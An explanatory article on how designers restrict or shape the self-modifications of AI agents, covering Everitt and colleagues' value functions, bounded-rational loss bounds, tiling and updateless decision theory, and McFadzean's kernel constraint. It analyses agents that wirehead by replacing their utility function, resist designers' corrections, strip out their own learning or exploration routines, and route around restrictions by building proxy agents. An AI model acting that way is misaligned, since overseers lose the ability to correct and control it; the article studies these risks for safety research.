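# Restricting the self-modifications an agent may choose: approaches, formal results and limits

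## What is the difference between restricting an agent's self-modifications and shaping its preferences?

Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own future policy, goals, reasoning or code. A program that patches its own source code modifies itself. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer also modifies itself, under the broad definition in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). Researchers were studying self-modifying agents in theory well before anyone could build useful ones, as people now do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a pattern common to many current AI agents, in which the agent proposes an update to itself, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new checkpoint (a saved copy of its trained parameters), and an automated gate accepts or rejects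 it.

Designers of a self-modifying agent want some assurance about how it will behave after it has rewritten itself, perhaps many times. There are two broad ways to get it. They can restrict which changes the agent may choose, whatever it prefers, or they can leave every change open and build the agent to prefer not to make the harmful ones.

### Agents and their successors

In the formal work, an agent acts in rounds. In each round it takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever the environment sends back. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and the agent's policy is the rule that maps each history to a next action. Its utility function assigns a number to every course of events, and the agent tries to make the expected value of that number high. Everitt and colleagues score each round between 0 and 1 and add the scores with a discount factor γ, a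 number below 1 that makes later rounds count for less, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here. A program that plays better after a thousand games still follows the same rule from histories to actions, and the games are part of its history. To model self-modification, Everitt and colleagues make every action a pair, consisting of a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that will govern the agent in the next round. An agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing its current policy or function again. The agent that acts after a change is called the successor, as is any separate agent that the first one builds. The model lets the agent make any change at any moment. This deliberately overstates what real systems can do, because if an agent with unlimited opportunities avoids harmful changes, one less able to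 modify itself has fewer chances to make them.

Their running example is a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It submits strings such as "Knight F3" and gets back the state of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program's utility in each round is the reward it has just received. The designers expect it to look for good moves, but because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command, setAgentUtility, which the program can use to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, a lost game is worth as much to the program as a won one, so it has no reason to play chess and some reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

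### Two decision rules

Write s for the agent's current state, M for the set of all modifications (with "no change" among them), and E(s, m) for the number that the agent's evaluation assigns to making modification m in state s. A constraint approach marks off a part of M, the admissible set Adm(s), and has the agent follow this rule:

m* = the m in Adm(s) with the highest E(s, m)

A preference approach drops the restriction and puts the work into the evaluation:

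m* = the m in M with the highest E(s, m), where the designer has chosen E so that harmful changes score low

In the chess program, a constraint removes the command from the list of options, and the program picks the best of what remains. This works without improving how the program evaluates options, and the command might well have scored highest if it had stayed on the list.

Shaping the program's preferences leaves the command available but changes how the program evaluates it. As an invented example, let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so that a constant score of x per round adds up to 10x. Suppose the program earns an average reward of 0.6 per round now, and would earn 0.1 after the command because it would then play arbitrary moves. If the program judges the future by the function it will have after the change, which scores each round 1, the command is worth 10 and ordinary play is worth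 6, so it issues the command. If it judges by its current function, the command is worth only 1 and ordinary play is still worth 6, so it doesn't. To make this better evaluation, the program must correctly forecast how its successor will play and score that play with its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove, under assumptions, that an agent that does both makes only changes that are harmless by its original function.

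So far the constrained program and the preference-shaped one behave alike, but they differ when the payoffs change. Suppose an opponent promises to resign every later game once the program has issued the command, so that the program's reward rises to 0.9 per round however badly it plays. Under the program's current utility function, issuing the command is now worth 9 and not issuing it is worth 6, so the preference-shaped program issues it. The constrained program does not, because the change is inadmissible whatever the payoff. Which program behaves better depends on what the designers wanted. Taking the offer was correct if they cared about wins, but a disaster if they wanted a program that continues to value chess, in which case they failed to include that goal in the utility function.

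A cruder way to use preferences is to have the utility function penalise self-modification itself. Everitt and colleagues mention this option but do not pursue it. Some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that finds the same moves in less time, and a penalty that spares only the useful ones may be hard to write.

A designer can both restrict an agent's self-modifications and shape its preferences. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an architecture in which a "constraint structure" contains only hard limits, including limits on what learning may change, while preferences enter the agent elsewhere. Components that do not learn enforce the limits, which can change only with explicit approval.

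### How designers draw the admissible set

Proposals for Adm(s) come in four kinds.

*Undefined evaluation.* *Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel* (McFadzean, 2025, with the language model ChatGPT 5.2 listed as co-author) makes E a partial function. E has no value for changes that would destroy the agent's protected core, and Adm(s) is the set of changes for which E is defined.

The Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2007, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected future utility.

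A statistical or capacity test can restrict which self-modifications an agent may make. The gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) admits an edit only on statistical evidence of improvement, and it bounds the risk over an unlimited series of edits. A capacity limit caps how complex the learner may become. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that without such a limit, an agent can grow until a finite amount of corrective feedback no longer generalises.

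One way to restrict self-modification is to keep a component fixed. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the system that proposes improvements cannot edit the criteria for accepting them. *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent that rewrites its own code under review, cannot delete or demote its five core principles.

These restrictions would treat the chess command differently. A proof requirement blocks it because "this command will win more games" is false, and a sound proof system does not prove false statements. A statistical test blocks it once trial games show the win rate falling. A fixed component blocks it if the designers fixed the utility function. Undefined evaluation blocks it only if the designers defined the core so that adopting an always-satisfied function counts as losing the core. A capacity limit, used alone, allows the command, because a function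 that always returns 1 is about as simple as a function can be. Each restriction stops the changes that its criterion rules out, which may not be the changes the designers meant to stop.

The strictest possible restriction allows an agent no self-modifications at all. Everitt and colleagues note that if the set of available policies or utility functions has a single member, their model reduces to a standard agent that cannot modify itself. McFadzean similarly notes that a gate that never accepts a bad change may, if it is strict enough, reject the good ones too. *Explaining Axionic Alignment I* (2025), a plain-language guide to his framework, points out that the resulting agent can still act, plan and reason, but cannot rewrite the machinery it uses to do so. McFadzean accepts this limit on capability, but it is a serious drawback for a designer who wants a self-improving agent. Safety alone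 is therefore a poor measure of a constraint, since forbidding every change always keeps out the harmful ones. The difficulty is allowing some useful changes without also allowing harmful ones.

### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Whether a preference survives self-modification depends on which successors an agent with that preference would approve. A property is reflectively consistent if agents with it can approve successors that also have it, and reflectively stable if they approve only such successors. In *Reflective stability*, the alignment theorist Yudkowsky uses the standard example of stability, an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. A successor with other aims would make fewer paperclips, so the agent builds only successors that share its aim.

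Yudkowsky classes the satisficer as consistent but not stable. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold, whereas a maximiser requires the best plan available. The satisficer seems safer because, with a target of 9 paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made 10, and has no reason to turn the rest of the world into more. It will approve another satisficer, but it may equally approve a maximiser, since it expects the maximiser's results to reach the threshold too.

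Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives a reason to expect a satisficer to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser for a given utility function always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes another. Becoming a maximiser therefore gives at least as high an expected utility as remaining a satisficer, unless others punish maximisers for being maximisers. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, this change may be a simpler way to reach its utility threshold than working out a complicated plan.

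That makes the switch acceptable, but BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, found a case that makes it compulsory. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows that as a satisficer she will take the 9, because it meets her threshold. Her expected utility before the toss is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, and her expected utility would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximiser to meet her threshold. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, concludes that satisficers are not always reflectively consistent.

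Other commenters objected that the problem comes from the definition. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, then 9 and 10 are worth the same to her, both designs score 8.5, and she gains nothing by rewriting herself. This is right, but so is Armstrong's answer that such an agent already maximises a bounded utility function. Another reply was that a satisficer that commits to a whole strategy in advance can plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. But it then behaves as a maximiser would in this game, so it loses the mildness that made satisficers appealing.

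A constraint could keep the agent a satisficer by forbidding it to become a maximiser. Armstrong allows for this, though he thinks the ban would have to be extremely well written to catch every variant. For example, one commenter pointed out that a satisficer with no access to its own code could build a separate maximiser.

### Routes around a restriction, and preferences that change

That worry is the opening argument for the preference approach, and it is older than the satisficer example. Omohundro (2008) argued that if designers locked up a system's hardware and withheld access to its machine code, a capable system would treat these obstacles as problems to solve on the way to its goal, and would break the protection if the benefit were great enough. In a talk from the same year, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he describes two workarounds that leave the original code untouched. The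 system could build proxy agents to run the computations it is barred from running, or it could write a second program that runs on top of the first and make all its changes there. He thought that a built-in revulsion against self-editing would fail in the same way, so his argument covers any measure that makes self-editing difficult or unpleasant while the agent's goals still favour the result. Everitt and colleagues share this concern and judge that getting agents not to want to self-modify "should yield the more robust solution".

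This argument is based on what capable agents would plausibly do, and it does not apply unchanged to the constraint rule. A lock is outside the agent's decision-making, so the agent can compare outcomes with and without it and plan accordingly. An agent that compares only the modifications in Adm(s) never evaluates the excluded ones. But the agent also chooses ordinary actions, which Adm(s) does not cover. If "write a second chess program with a different utility function" counts as an ordinary action, the agent may prefer it, and the constraint will achieve nothing even though the agent obeys it. How far Omohundro's objection still applies therefore depends on how much the designers managed to classify as self-modification.

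The case for constraints starts with the weaknesses of preferences. *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* (2025), a post on McFadzean's framework, holds that values are underspecified, "fragile under self‑modification", and easy to game once an agent optimises hard enough. It adds that an agent which assigns a number to every future can trade away its own integrity for a large enough reward, much as the chess program did when its opponent offered to resign. The post supports its claim of fragility with argument but no measurements, and the claim is too general. The chess program that judges by its future function is fragile in this way, but the one that judges by its present function rejects the same command.

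Even so, this protection is incomplete. Such an agent rates a successor lower only where the successor would act differently from how the agent's current function recommends. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) defines an agent that evaluates the future by its current reward function, but reports simulations in which the agent fails to preserve that function. Sometimes an agent's current goals also give it good reason to change them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds to its utility function a preference for retaliating even when this harms the agent itself, and lets its rivals see the change in order to deter them.

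Neither approach supplies good goals. *Explaining Axionic Alignment I* concedes that an agent whose constraints keep it stable may still pursue dangerous ends. On the preference side, Yudkowsky, in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee the killings and his current values oppose them. A paperclip maximiser refuses a pill that would make it benevolent by the same reasoning. An agent that improves itself can be expected to correct a mistaken belief about general relativity, because the mistake hinders its goals, but a wrong goal doesn't hinder anything the agent cares about.

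## What has been proved about agents that keep their goals by preference?

The preference approach relies on agents wanting to keep the goals they have. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would want this. An agent will get more of what it wants if its later versions want the same thing, so it has a reason to protect its utility function from change. Omohundro called this tendency a drive, meaning that it appears unless designers explicitly counteract it. He also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself vengeful to deter rivals.

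This argument does not specify how an agent evaluates a future in which it has changed, and the later proofs depend on that. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) gave a formal version and concluded that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to. But Everitt and colleagues point out that his proposition establishes only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Other optimal policies may modify it. Hibbard excludes these by assuming that the agent modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better. Without that assumption, the proposition does not determine what the agent will do. It even holds for an agent that ignores how self-modification will change its behaviour, and such an agent can wreck itself without expecting any loss.

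### Three ways to value a changed future

Everitt and colleagues model an agent whose every action also chooses its next policy or utility function. Their proofs assume modification-independence, which means that self-modification does not itself raise or lower utility, and that the percepts the agent expects depend on its actions in the world but not on changes to its own code.

In round t, the agent has utility function u_t and policy π_t. To value an action in round t, the agent adds up the utility it expects from round t onwards, multiplying the utility of round k by γ^(k−t). The designer must decide which utility function scores round k and which policy the agent expects to choose the action in round k. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that differ in these two choices.

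| Value function | Scores round k with | Expects moves from | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | u_(k+1), the function the agent will have after acting in round k | the present policy | seeks it | an agent that cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | u_t, the present function | the present policy | indifferent | self-damage |
| Realistic | u_t, the present function | π_k, the policy the agent will have by then | avoids harmful changes | resistance to correction |

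An invented example with two rounds and no discounting shows how the three differ. A robot waters a greenhouse, and its utility in each round is the share of the plants it waters. In round 1 it has three options. It can water normally, reaching 0.8 of the plants in each round. It can use high pressure and reach 0.9 in round 1, but the spray will damage its controller, and it will water nothing in round 2. Or it can spend part of round 1 replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then waters 0.5 of the plants in round 1 and 0.1 in round 2, when it moves arbitrarily.

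| Option | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water normally | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = **1.6** |
| Use high pressure | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 0.8 = **1.7** | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 |
| Replace the function | 1 + 1 = **2** | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |

The hedonistic robot replaces its function, the ignorant robot damages itself, and the realistic robot waters normally. The realistic column also shows what each option actually achieves, as measured by the original function.

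### The theorems, and the induction behind the main one

Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues generalises the hedonistic robot's choice. A policy that always switches to the constant function gets the highest possible score in every round, so it is optimal after any history, however badly the agent then performs by its original function. The result also holds if the hedonistic agent correctly forecasts its later policy, because the new function gives the highest score to whatever that policy does. In the worst outcome Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its scores, and people may find it hard to stop. The agent may instead become harmless and not mind being switched off. They leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

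Two policies that take the same actions in the world have the same ignorant value, even if they make different self-modifications (Theorem 15). An ignorant agent is therefore indifferent between keeping its policy and damaging it, and its tie-breaking rule determines which it does. The watering robot strictly prefers to damage itself only because the damage in that example comes with a better first round. Everitt and colleagues expect that designers who assume an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will produce ignorant agents by default.

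Theorem 16 is the positive result. Let the first policy, π_1, be optimal by the realistic value function, and let Q(h, a) be the realistic value, by the original function u_1, of taking action a after history h. Then for every round t and every series of percepts,

Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π_1(h)),

where h is the history that those percepts and the agent's own actions produce. Whatever policy the agent has adopted by round t, it acts as well by the original function as the first policy would have.

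The proof starts from the assumption that the agent acts optimally in round 1. Suppose that it also acts optimally in round t, when it picks a move and a successor policy π_(t+1), but that this successor would act suboptimally after some percept e′. The agent could have made the same move and chosen π_1 as the successor instead. Judged by u_1, π_1 would do strictly better after e′ and at least as well after every other percept. Since the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, its expected utility would have been strictly higher with π_1, which contradicts the supposition that it acted optimally in round t. So π_(t+1) acts optimally after every percept, and the same reasoning applies to each later round.

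The argument holds only if π_1 is on the list of policies the agent can choose. No list in the model can contain every policy, so Everitt and colleagues prove separately that a designer can always add an optimal policy to the list.

This is stronger than Hibbard's proposition because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The agent may still adopt faster code, or even a different utility function, as long as the new version acts equally well by u_1. The reflectively stable property is therefore good performance by u_1 rather than keeping u_1 itself.

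### Where the guarantee stops

Theorem 16 covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. Suppose the watering robot's policy never drains the water tank. The robot loses nothing by adopting a successor that would behave badly after draining the tank, because it expects that no version of itself will do so. Everitt and colleagues argue that bad behaviour on unreachable histories should never affect what the agent does. This is right within the model, but if an operator takes over the controls for one round and drains the tank, the robot continues from a history that the theorem does not cover.

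The theorem also does not rule out tampering with the agent's inputs. A realistic robot whose utility depends on a moisture sensor will keep its utility function, but it may still pour water on the sensor. Everitt and colleagues call such tampering wireheading and treat it as a separate problem from self-modification.

Omohundro's vengeful agent violates modification-independence, so it is not a counterexample. What happens to the agent next depends on how it has changed its own code, because its rivals see the change and respond to it.

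The realistic agent must also know in advance what each modification will do to it. Everitt and colleagues name this as the next assumption to relax, so that an agent could learn the consequences instead.

Even when every assumption holds, the agent pursues u_1 whether or not u_1 is what its designers want. Suppose they realise that a quarter of the plants the robot waters are cacti, which the watering kills. They want to install a new function under which the robot would water 0.6 of the plants instead of 0.8. By its present function the robot would lose 0.2 in every round, so it has a reason to stop them. The theorem doesn't cover this resistance, because the model includes only changes that the agent makes to itself. The resistance is still a safe inference from how the agent values futures, since any action that reliably blocks the correction with little loss of utility scores higher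 than allowing it. Utility indifference is one scheme meant to remove this incentive, by compensating the agent for any utility it would lose through a correction.

A realistic agent may also want to remove useful routines that its designers built in. If it learns its values by revising u_1 as evidence comes in, it will want to modify itself to stop learning, because the revised function may lead it to choose actions that are not the best under the current u_1. If it sometimes takes random actions to avoid settling on false beliefs about the world, it may remove that routine too, because random actions typically lower its expected utility.

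### What happens when the agent optimises imperfectly

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but replace the perfect agent with an ε-optimiser, which may take any action whose value is within ε of the best. One might expect such an agent to lose about ε and no more. Their Theorem 7 instead bounds the expected loss from round t onwards, valued in round t, by

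min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The first term grows exponentially with t, until the agent may be losing everything there is to lose.

Discounting causes this, because a loss of δ that begins in round t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ in round 1. A successor that will fail far enough in the future therefore has almost the same value in round 1 as one that will never fail, so it falls within the tolerance.

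Tětek and colleagues construct a case that comes within a factor of γ of the bound. Each policy in a series hands over to the next, and all of them choose the good action up to a certain round and the bad one from then on. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 10, and a tolerance of ε = 0.1 is 1% of that. The series can earn 1 in each of the first 44 rounds and 0 from round 45 on. Evaluated in round 1, this failure reduces the total by 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, so the first policy is within the tolerance. Evaluated in round 45, the loss is the full 10. If γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is again 1% of the maximum, the switch to the bad action can come after 459 rounds.

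An ε-optimiser can also accept a large loss if it is unlikely enough. Suppose some percept has a probability of 0.01 in round 1, and a successor would get no reward after seeing it. With γ = 0.9, the rewards from round 2 onwards are worth 9, so choosing this successor lowers expected value by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. If ε is at least 0.09, the agent may choose this successor even though it may fail completely in round 2. This is why the bound holds only on average over percepts.

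An agent that can't modify itself could also follow a fixed policy that works for 44 rounds and then stops, and judged from round 1, that policy would be within ε of the best. The contrast Tětek and colleagues draw depends on their assumption that an ε-optimiser without self-modification stays within ε of the best in every situation it reaches, because the same decision procedure keeps making the choices. A self-modifying agent can replace that procedure. Its choice of successor must be within ε of the best, but the successor's own choices need not be.

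How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about later rounds, the total loss as seen from round 1 never exceeds ε, which should matter little to them. If they chose a discount factor only because long-range planning required too much computation, they may lose most of what they wanted. Tětek and colleagues note that these are worst cases, which not every imperfect agent will reach. But a designer who wants a guarantee needs a worst-case bound, and here the bound eventually becomes too weak to guarantee anything.

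Inaccurate knowledge, by contrast, causes a loss whose bound does not grow over time. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by at most ε in any round may overrate its chosen action by up to ε per round and underrate the best alternative by as much, so it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.2 out of 10. If its utility function is right but its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01, the bound is about 1.65 out of 10, a large loss for a small error. In both cases the agent optimises perfectly by its own slightly mistaken standards, so Theorem 16 applies to it, and it adopts only successors that also act optimally by those standards. These successors inherit the error at its original size. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too steeply.

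These bounds are reassuring only if the error is small on every history. A utility function that is nearly always right but badly wrong in one kind of situation has a large ε, and at ε = 0.5 the bound already allows the agent to lose everything. The mistaken beliefs also concern only the environment, and the agent still knows exactly how each possible successor would act. An agent that misjudges its successors will choose among them imperfectly, so it seems closer to the ε-optimiser, whose losses can grow.

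Setting ε to 0 in Theorem 7 gives a shorter proof of Theorem 16. Everitt and colleagues state Theorem 16 for every series of percepts, but Tětek and colleagues add that it holds only almost surely, meaning that exceptions with probability zero are possible. This correction seems unnecessary, because both papers assume that every percept always has a positive probability. Every finite series of percepts therefore also has a positive probability and cannot be an exception.

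### Agents that others can predict

Modification-independence rules out environments that react to the agent's self-modifications. But if other agents can predict this one, it can gain by rewriting itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for agents that have no such incentive. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. Earlier work on tiling studied agents that must prove facts about their successors, and it ran into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far a proof system can prove its own soundness. Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility using probabilities, where that obstacle does not arise.

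The counterfactual mugging puzzle shows why predictors matter. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

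Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this incentive. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. It pays the $10 anyway, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy involving self-modification if the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so in a fair environment the two have the same expected utility.

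Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single computation settles every choice, so the agent never has to trust a later version of itself. A realistic agent cannot work out all of its successor's actions in advance, so it must trust the successor on more general grounds.

UDT 1.0 comes closer to this. It chooses one action at a time, picking the action with the highest expected utility under the prior, given that the agent takes that action when it sees the current observation. But it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions and cannot remember the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, the expected payoff is $5q for red and $10(1 − q) for green. It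 therefore presses red whenever q is above 2/3, and it would gain from a modification that fixed both choices as green.

A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The main result in *Understanding Trust*, its Theorem 3, states that the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, under five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
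- *Fine-grained fairness.* A self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as pretending to perform it while the agent's policy already contains the response that it would have forced.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* Consider the agent's responses to two observations together. The agent expects at least as much from "whatever response my search for the best pair selects" as from the best pair itself, without knowing which response that is.
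- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the best response to the other observation, considered alone, is the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it chooses by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will select.

The proof shows that a self-modifying action m is worth no more than the best ordinary action. By fine-grained fairness, m is worth the same as pretending to perform it when the response it would force happens anyway. Pretending is an ordinary action, so this combination is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action and a response. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much from taking a suitable ordinary action and choosing its response by searching for the best pair. By action coordination, it can replace that search with its usual one, over the response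 alone. It already knows that it will respond by its usual rule, so supposing this doesn't change the expected value. This leaves the value of the best ordinary action as the upper bound on m's value.

Showing that an agent has no strict preference for self-modification is a weak result on its own, since the ignorant agent of Theorem 15 has none either. But that agent is indifferent because it overlooks the effects of the change. The updateless agent accounts for the forced response, so a modification that ties with the best ordinary action is harmless by the agent's own estimate.

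Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and acknowledge several weaknesses. They call the restriction to changes in a single response severe, though they expect future work can loosen it. Faith in joint argmax is also a strong assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent must also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which it can do without contradiction only in special frameworks that require too much computation to be practical.

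### Attempts to do without omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 manuscript, sums up these demands as a coherent prior and logical omniscience. A coherent prior obeys the laws of probability, and a logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of what it knows. An agent would need something close to both to satisfy the five named assumptions, though neither is one of them.

The prior is a difficulty for updateless agents in general. *Coherent Care*, an essay by a researcher preparing a further tiling theorem, accepts that UDT has a real drawback in requiring the decision procedure to supply a prior, and raises the question of which mathematical truths the prior should include. The problem is worse for an agent with limited time to think. Demski and colleagues suggest building such an agent on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements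 before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent's early probabilities can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made at the start are close to arbitrary.

The manuscript weakens the assumption of faith in joint argmax by allowing the agent to underestimate the best pair by some amount ε. It shows that the agent then prefers a self-modification to the best ordinary action by at most the same ε. It then lets the agent learn over many rounds, using a design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer in which hypotheses recommend actions and predict their rewards, and the agent compares these predictions with the rewards it receives. Under further assumptions, the agent's preference for self-modification, averaged over the first T rounds, tends to zero as T grows.

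An average can tend to zero even if the agent strongly prefers a harmful change in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. This hardly matters for ordinary mistakes, but a single bad round is enough for an agent to make a harmful change to itself that can't be reversed.

The main version of the result also needs branch independence, which means that the agent's probabilities for its choice at one observation do not depend on its choice at another. The manuscript gives an example of how an agent without it can pick the worse action. Action A is worth 0.9 if the agent chooses well at the other observation and 0.2 if it chooses badly. Action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases, so A is better in both. But if the agent believes that it will choose badly at the other observation if it picks A and well if it picks B, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, and picks B.

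The manuscript proposes two ways to do without branch independence. The first guarantees tiling only in situations where the action the agent takes is best regardless of its other choice, a restriction that may exclude the best outcome overall. The second commits the agent to trying every combination of ordinary actions and responses infinitely often, but ever more rarely. This recovers the best outcome, though not for an agent that acts only once. The manuscript assumes, without proof, that the agent would keep this commitment, but Everitt and colleagues warned that an agent may remove its own exploration routine because exploring lowers its expected utility.

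Every version is limited to one changed response and assumes that the agent and its successor share a single set of probabilities. If the successor forms its own, the proof has to compare two sets. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves that case open, so its results apply to an agent that changes one of its own responses, but not yet to one that builds a successor with separate probabilities.

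## Does leaving some changes unevaluated differ from ranking them last?

The agents in these theorems can choose any modification, and they avoid harmful ones because of how they value the future. A constraint can instead leave harmful changes without a value, so the agent cannot compare them with other options. David McFadzean proposed this in *Constitutive Domain Restrictions for Reflective Self-Modification* (14 December 2025). He holds that leaving a change without a value differs in kind from giving it a terrible one. The agent behaves differently only when no option is completely safe and the designer has not provided for that case.

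McFadzean published the paper himself, through his Axionic Agency Lab. *Axionic Agency Lab* (2025), a summary of the lab's announcement, gives its subject as the conditions under which a self-modifying system counts as an agent. The paper's definitions and proof appear in a reader's notes, *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*. According to their index, *Axionic Papers*, the notes include the reader's own interpretations, and the reader covered 78 papers in a little over three days. The index refers readers to the lab for the authoritative text.

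### How the partial evaluation works

Let m(s) be the state that results when the agent makes modification m in state s. Let K(s) be 1 if the agent's protected core is intact in state s, and 0 if it is not. The evaluation is a partial function,

E : S × M ⇀ ℝ,

where S is the set of states, M is the set of modifications and ℝ is the set of real numbers. The half-arrow means that E gives a number for some pairs (s, m) and nothing for others. It gives nothing whenever K(m(s)) = 0. The admissible set contains the modifications that do have a value:

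Adm(s) = { m in M : E(s, m) is defined }.

The agent makes the modification in Adm(s) with the highest value. Modifications outside Adm(s) have no value, so they have no place in the ranking, not even last. Similarly, 6/0 can't be sorted by size with 6/3 and 6/2 because it is undefined.

McFadzean calls the core the sovereign kernel, and describes it as the least an agent needs in order to evaluate its own future. It has three parts:

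- *Reflective control.* No irreversible self-modification happens without passing through the agent's evaluation. A background process that could rewrite the agent's code unchecked would violate this.
- *Diachronic authorship.* The successor continues the agent that made the choice, so that what the agent decides now is what the successor carries out.
- *Semantic fidelity.* The successor keeps the standards by which the agent judges whether an interpretation of its goals makes sense. Its picture of the world may change completely. A greenhouse robot could learn biochemistry and revise what it means by a healthy plant, but it could not loosen its standards until "healthy" covered dead plants.

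The core includes no particular goal. The *Axionic Agency FAQ* allows an agent to choose new values as long as it remains able to evaluate. A chess program under this constraint could therefore change its goal from winning to losing, if it made the change through its own evaluation and continued to interpret "losing" properly.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's central result, the reflective stability theorem, states that an agent that chooses only from Adm(s) never chooses a modification that destroys its core. If a modification m would destroy the core, then K(m(s)) = 0, so E(s, m) is undefined and m is not in Adm(s). The agent therefore does not choose m.

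This proof is valid, but the only fact it uses about the core is that E is undefined where the core is lost, so it works equally well for any other property. If K(s) is 1 when the agent's code contains the word "tulip", the same steps prove that the agent never chooses to delete its last "tulip". An earlier post by McFadzean, *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* (2025), counts adopting the view that "only my agency matters" among the changes that destroy the core. With K defined that way, the theorem implies that the agent never chooses to become an egoist, although the proof uses no facts about egoism.

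The notes compare McFadzean's theorem with type soundness. In a type-sound programming language, a program that passes the compiler's checks never applies an operation to the wrong kind of data. Type soundness is harder to prove, because the compiler checks the program's text and the proof must connect that text with what happens when the program runs. In McFadzean's theorem, "admissible" already implies "preserves the core", so the proof doesn't need to make such a connection. The equivalent of type soundness would be a proof that some practical check on a modification's code passes only modifications that preserve the core.

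The notes largely concede this, acknowledging that the definition moves the problem to specifying and enforcing K. *On Kernel Boundaries* (2025), a summary of McFadzean's reply to critics who accused him of assuming his conclusion, distinguishes defining a boundary from showing that it holds when an agent works against it. His example is a gate that rejects any proposal that would set gate_enabled to false. The gate checks what the proposal would make possible, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

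This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity. A bank has to decide who may open the vault before anyone can test the lock, and that decision isn't circular. But a program can check gate_enabled because it is a single setting, and the example doesn't show how a gate would check authorship or semantic fidelity, which are not settings. *Axionic Agency VI.3 — Verifiable Kernel Integrity via Inadmissibility* describes a working gate that rejected forged and replayed authorisations in every test, though the system it protected did no learning or planning.

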